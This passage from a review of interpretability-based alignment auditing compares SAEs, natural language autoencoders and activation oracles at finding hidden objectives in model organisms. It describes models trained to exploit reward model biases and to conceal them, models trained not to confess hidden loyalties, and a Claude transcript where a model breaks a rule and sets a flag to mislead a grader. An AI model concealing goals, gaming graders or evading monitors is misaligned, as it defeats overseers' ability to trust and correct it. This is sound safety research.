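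According to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly. The model also exploited biases outside the 47 it was trained to exploit, so it had apparently learned a general goal of scoring well rather than 47 separate habits. At first it readily revealed this goal, so the researchers also trained it to hide its reasons.

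After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to name its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, all of which found the documents about reward models in the training data and could then read the list of biases or ask the model for it.

The fourth team had no access to the training data, which Anthropic considers crucial, but it also lacked other tools. According to a summary in *AI safety at the frontier*, it had only regular API access, while one of the winning teams had the data and unrestricted sampling but no SAEs. The winning team wrote the start of a private note for the model, ending in "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. An auditor could therefore win without an SAE, but four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed.

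The fastest team used an SAE, and one researcher found the key documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active latents. One of them was most active on training documents about the biases of reward models. But the researchers found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence. The SAE may therefore only have matched one text about misbehaving AI with another, rather than exposing reasoning that was missing from the model's output.

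A second case is better evidence for the SAE. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text only turns up more recipes. But the latents active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward model biases. The researchers switched these latents on and off and confirmed that the latents help cause the model to add chocolate. As in the work on sparse feature circuits, the candidates came from an SAE trained on reconstruction, and the researchers then tested them by intervention.

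### Agents as auditors

A person who knows the answer can't play the game again, so Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic built AI agents that can play it many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to get stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also used this game to develop the agent.

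Pooling matters because a single success is hard to recognize. If each run has a 13% chance of being correct, ten independent runs would include at least one correct report about 75% of the time. But on average almost nine of the ten reports would be wrong, and the auditor of a real model would have to work out which to believe.

The researchers found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. But the SAE's value depended on what it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that Bricken's agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model organism's data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about reward models.

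This could mean that the SAE worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data. It could also mean that an SAE only learns concepts that are common in its training text, and would miss a goal that a model pieced together from many documents. Either would be a problem for a real audit, because the auditor may not have the data and there may be no document that spells out the goal.

### An audit without the incriminating data

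Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text and used them on the same model organism. Both tools read the same layer, just before the middle of the model. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the original game. They ran it with different sets of tools, and with access to all, some or none of the organism's training data.

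| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of runs, against under 3% without an NLA | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining data only | No gain | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Won more often | No reliable gain |

The percentages in the first row come from Anthropic's announcement of the method. When the agent succeeded, it typically got the model to show a quirk, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, then ran the NLA on the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". These descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

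The results in the second row arose because the documents about reward models were in the pretraining data, where agents often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The NLA was almost a distraction from this strategy. Agents with all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining data, because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there. These win rates depend on the agent's habits as well as its tools.

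The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of quirks the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen to its cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the grading too. To win, a report had to show that the model knew its behaviours exploited documented biases of reward models. The rubric from Bricken's study gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so Fraser-Taliente's team added a clause about such evidence. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, and used the final version for every run.

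An agent that can't see the training data would have little chance of winning without such a clause. The clause also applies to SAEs, but it probably helps NLAs more, because their descriptions can state outright that a behaviour exploits a known bias. The 12–15% can't be compared with the 13% in the earlier study because the rubric, auditor and tools were different.

### Why the NLA did better than the SAE

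Both tools learned to reconstruct activations, so the gap between them is little evidence of whether reconstruction is a better objective than training on effects. One likely reason for the gap is that an SAE can only output latents in its dictionary. In their reports, the agents cited latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias. An NLA can express that idea by combining ordinary words, even if the idea never came up in its training text.

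The starting weights may matter just as much. The researchers started the NLA from the model organism, as they would in a real audit. The verbalizer had therefore already learned about the biases from a fictional Oxford study, an advantage the SAE lacked. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study.

When the verbalizer receives an activation about chocolate in a recipe, its answer might therefore come from what its own weights store about the study, even if the activation contains nothing about reward models. The auditor would still learn what the model had been taught, but the description would not show that the model was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

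The choice of layer provides some evidence against this explanation. NLAs trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. If the verbalizer's own knowledge were enough, those mentions should have prompted it to mention reward models as well, so the activations at the earlier layer probably supplied part of the answer. A direct test would be to start an NLA from an ordinary Haiku 3.5, which never read the fictional study, and use it on the same activations.

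The dependence on layer is also a practical problem. The researchers picked their layer because earlier work had found a reward-model-bias feature there, but someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no such guide. A layer two thirds of the way through the model is a natural default, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that depth for the NLAs in their five tests with known answers. An auditor who used that default on this model organism would have seen the quirks but not the hidden goal.

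Reconstruction training seems to have contributed something beyond the warm start. On nine test prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe, terms related to the hidden goal generally appeared more often in the NLA's output as training went on. The trend was uneven, with a spike about halfway through that the researchers can't explain.

### Secret words

A simpler kind of hidden knowledge gives a cleaner test of the starting weights. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the NLAs released for four open models, unchanged, to fine-tuned copies of those models. Each copy hinted at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never said it. The verbalizers had started from the original models, so their starting weights contained no information about which word a copy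 was hiding.

The descriptions still contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. As a control, the researchers looked only at the parts of the conversation that were identical for all three copies of a model. There, the descriptions contained the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. Text inversion can't explain this result, because the same text led to three different answers.

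So an NLA can read at least some hidden knowledge from the activations alone. But a secret word is a much easier target than a motive, because the model has to keep the word available to give hints about it, and a single noun is enough to name it.

### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned model on the same prompt. The difference should contain mainly what fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave such differences to NLAs trained only to describe ordinary activations.

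They first used word analogies to check whether the verbalizers could handle this kind of arithmetic. For example, the activation for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something like "queen". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

The researchers then used neutral prompts on models that hide a secret word, with 20 words for each of four base models. They recovered the word for most of the models. The best token positions came before the user's message, so the researchers could find the word before the model had written anything. A few of these successes are weaker evidence, because the NLAs produced "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every model.

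The difference at positions before the user's message is the same whatever the user writes, so fine-tuning evidently left a fixed trace in these models. A goal that a model learns gradually over a long training run, or that is active only in certain situations, might not leave such a trace.

A harder test used three models with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow kind of bad example. An AI agent had to use each tool's output to work out what each model had learned, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5. The table gives the average grade over five attempts.

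| Training examples | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The activation difference lens needs no training, and on average it beat both trained tools. It combines several existing techniques, including steering the model along the activation difference and reading off the words it makes more likely. In the last column, the agent saw no activations but could send up to five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

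The oracle, trained to answer questions and predict text, scored higher on average than the NLA, which was trained on reconstruction. This is one of the few direct comparisons on hidden traits between tools with different training objectives, but the objectives may not explain the result. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the important part only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated opening for the main finding. The NLA's style probably comes from Claude's summaries in the warm start, so a different warm start could narrow the gap.

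Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained two of the NLAs further on differences, adding a bonus to the reconstruction reward:

reward = −(reconstruction error) + α · (1 if the description contains the right word, otherwise 0)

They trained on six secret-word models, along with word analogies, and tested on seven models with other words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The bonus had rewarded naming the word, but the Qwen NLA also became less likely to use words such as "hint" or "secret", which show that the model is hiding something. An auditor who didn't know there was a secret word might have preferred the original NLA.

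### AuditBench

A single model organism, or a set of organisms that all hide words, is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

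An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the target model, and it ended each run by making ten guesses. The run succeeded if any of them was correct. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran the target model on all of them and returned the results, without looking inside the target model. One version gave the target model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so most of the benefit came from the variety of prompts.

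Among the tools that use activations, activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target model. Steering towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

As in the NLA audit, the tool that writes text did better than the SAE. The NLA and the oracle both write text, but the NLA learned to reconstruct activations and the oracle learned to answer questions. The AuditBench comparison is not tightly controlled, because the SAE read layer 50 and the oracle read layer 40, and the researchers filtered the SAE's output to keep positions where the active latents had a common theme.

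The agent may also be partly responsible for the SAE's poor results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent. The agent sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An experienced researcher might get more from an SAE, as the winner who needed only 90 minutes did.

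The results depended heavily on how the researchers instilled a behaviour. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the average stayed at about 34% with or without these tools. Tools that helped the agent with the easier models often made it do worse on the harder ones.

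In the auditing game used for the NLA audit, the organism also learned about its biases from documents, so its activations may contain an unusually explicit description of its own flaw. A model that learned to please reward models purely through trial and error might have no representation that is as easy to put into words as "known reward model biases".

### Objectives missing from the audits

No agent in these audits had an end-to-end SAE, a predictive concept decoder or a tool trained on interventions, so the audits can't show whether training on reconstruction or on causal effects is better for finding an unknown goal.

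The *Global Workspace* report comes closest to such a test. Its effect-based tool found revealing words in two models trained to misbehave, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with those models and could recognize the relevant words.

Researchers could run the missing comparison with existing methods. They would train an ordinary SAE and an end-to-end SAE on the same generic text and layer, label the latents in the same way, and give each SAE to the same agent. If the agent succeeded in 3% of runs with one SAE and 13% with the other, researchers would need about 110 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

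The result would probably depend on the goal. In the auditing game, the organism's goal affects its responses to everyday requests, such as those for recipes or code, which would suit an SAE trained to preserve the output. The comparison should therefore also include an organism whose goal affects its output only after a rare trigger.

### From audits to monitoring

Anthropic already uses NLAs on models that nobody deliberately made misaligned. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions prohibited macros in a script, but the model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing of the kind. Anyone reading the script could see that the variable was false, but the motive appears only in the NLA's descriptions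 and is the hardest part to check.

Such cases help explain why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a change Lindsey (2026) describes in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that only read a model's text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

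The compute required is an obstacle to using NLAs as monitors of this kind. The released verbalizers write about 130 tokens for every activation, and a conversation can contain thousands of activations. Torrielli and colleagues looked for a way to choose which activations to describe without using much compute. They used 4.7 million descriptions from conversations that involved either concealment or prompt injection, where outside text is meant to take over a model's task. They compared 13 signals from the model's own computation, such as how surprising each token was, with a simple classifier that used only each token's position in the conversation and who wrote it.

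The simple classifier picked relevant positions better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. On three of the four datasets, describing only 5% of positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing all of them. But the classifier learned from examples already labeled as relevant to a known threat. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have no such labels, and would have to describe many more positions or risk missing relevant ones.
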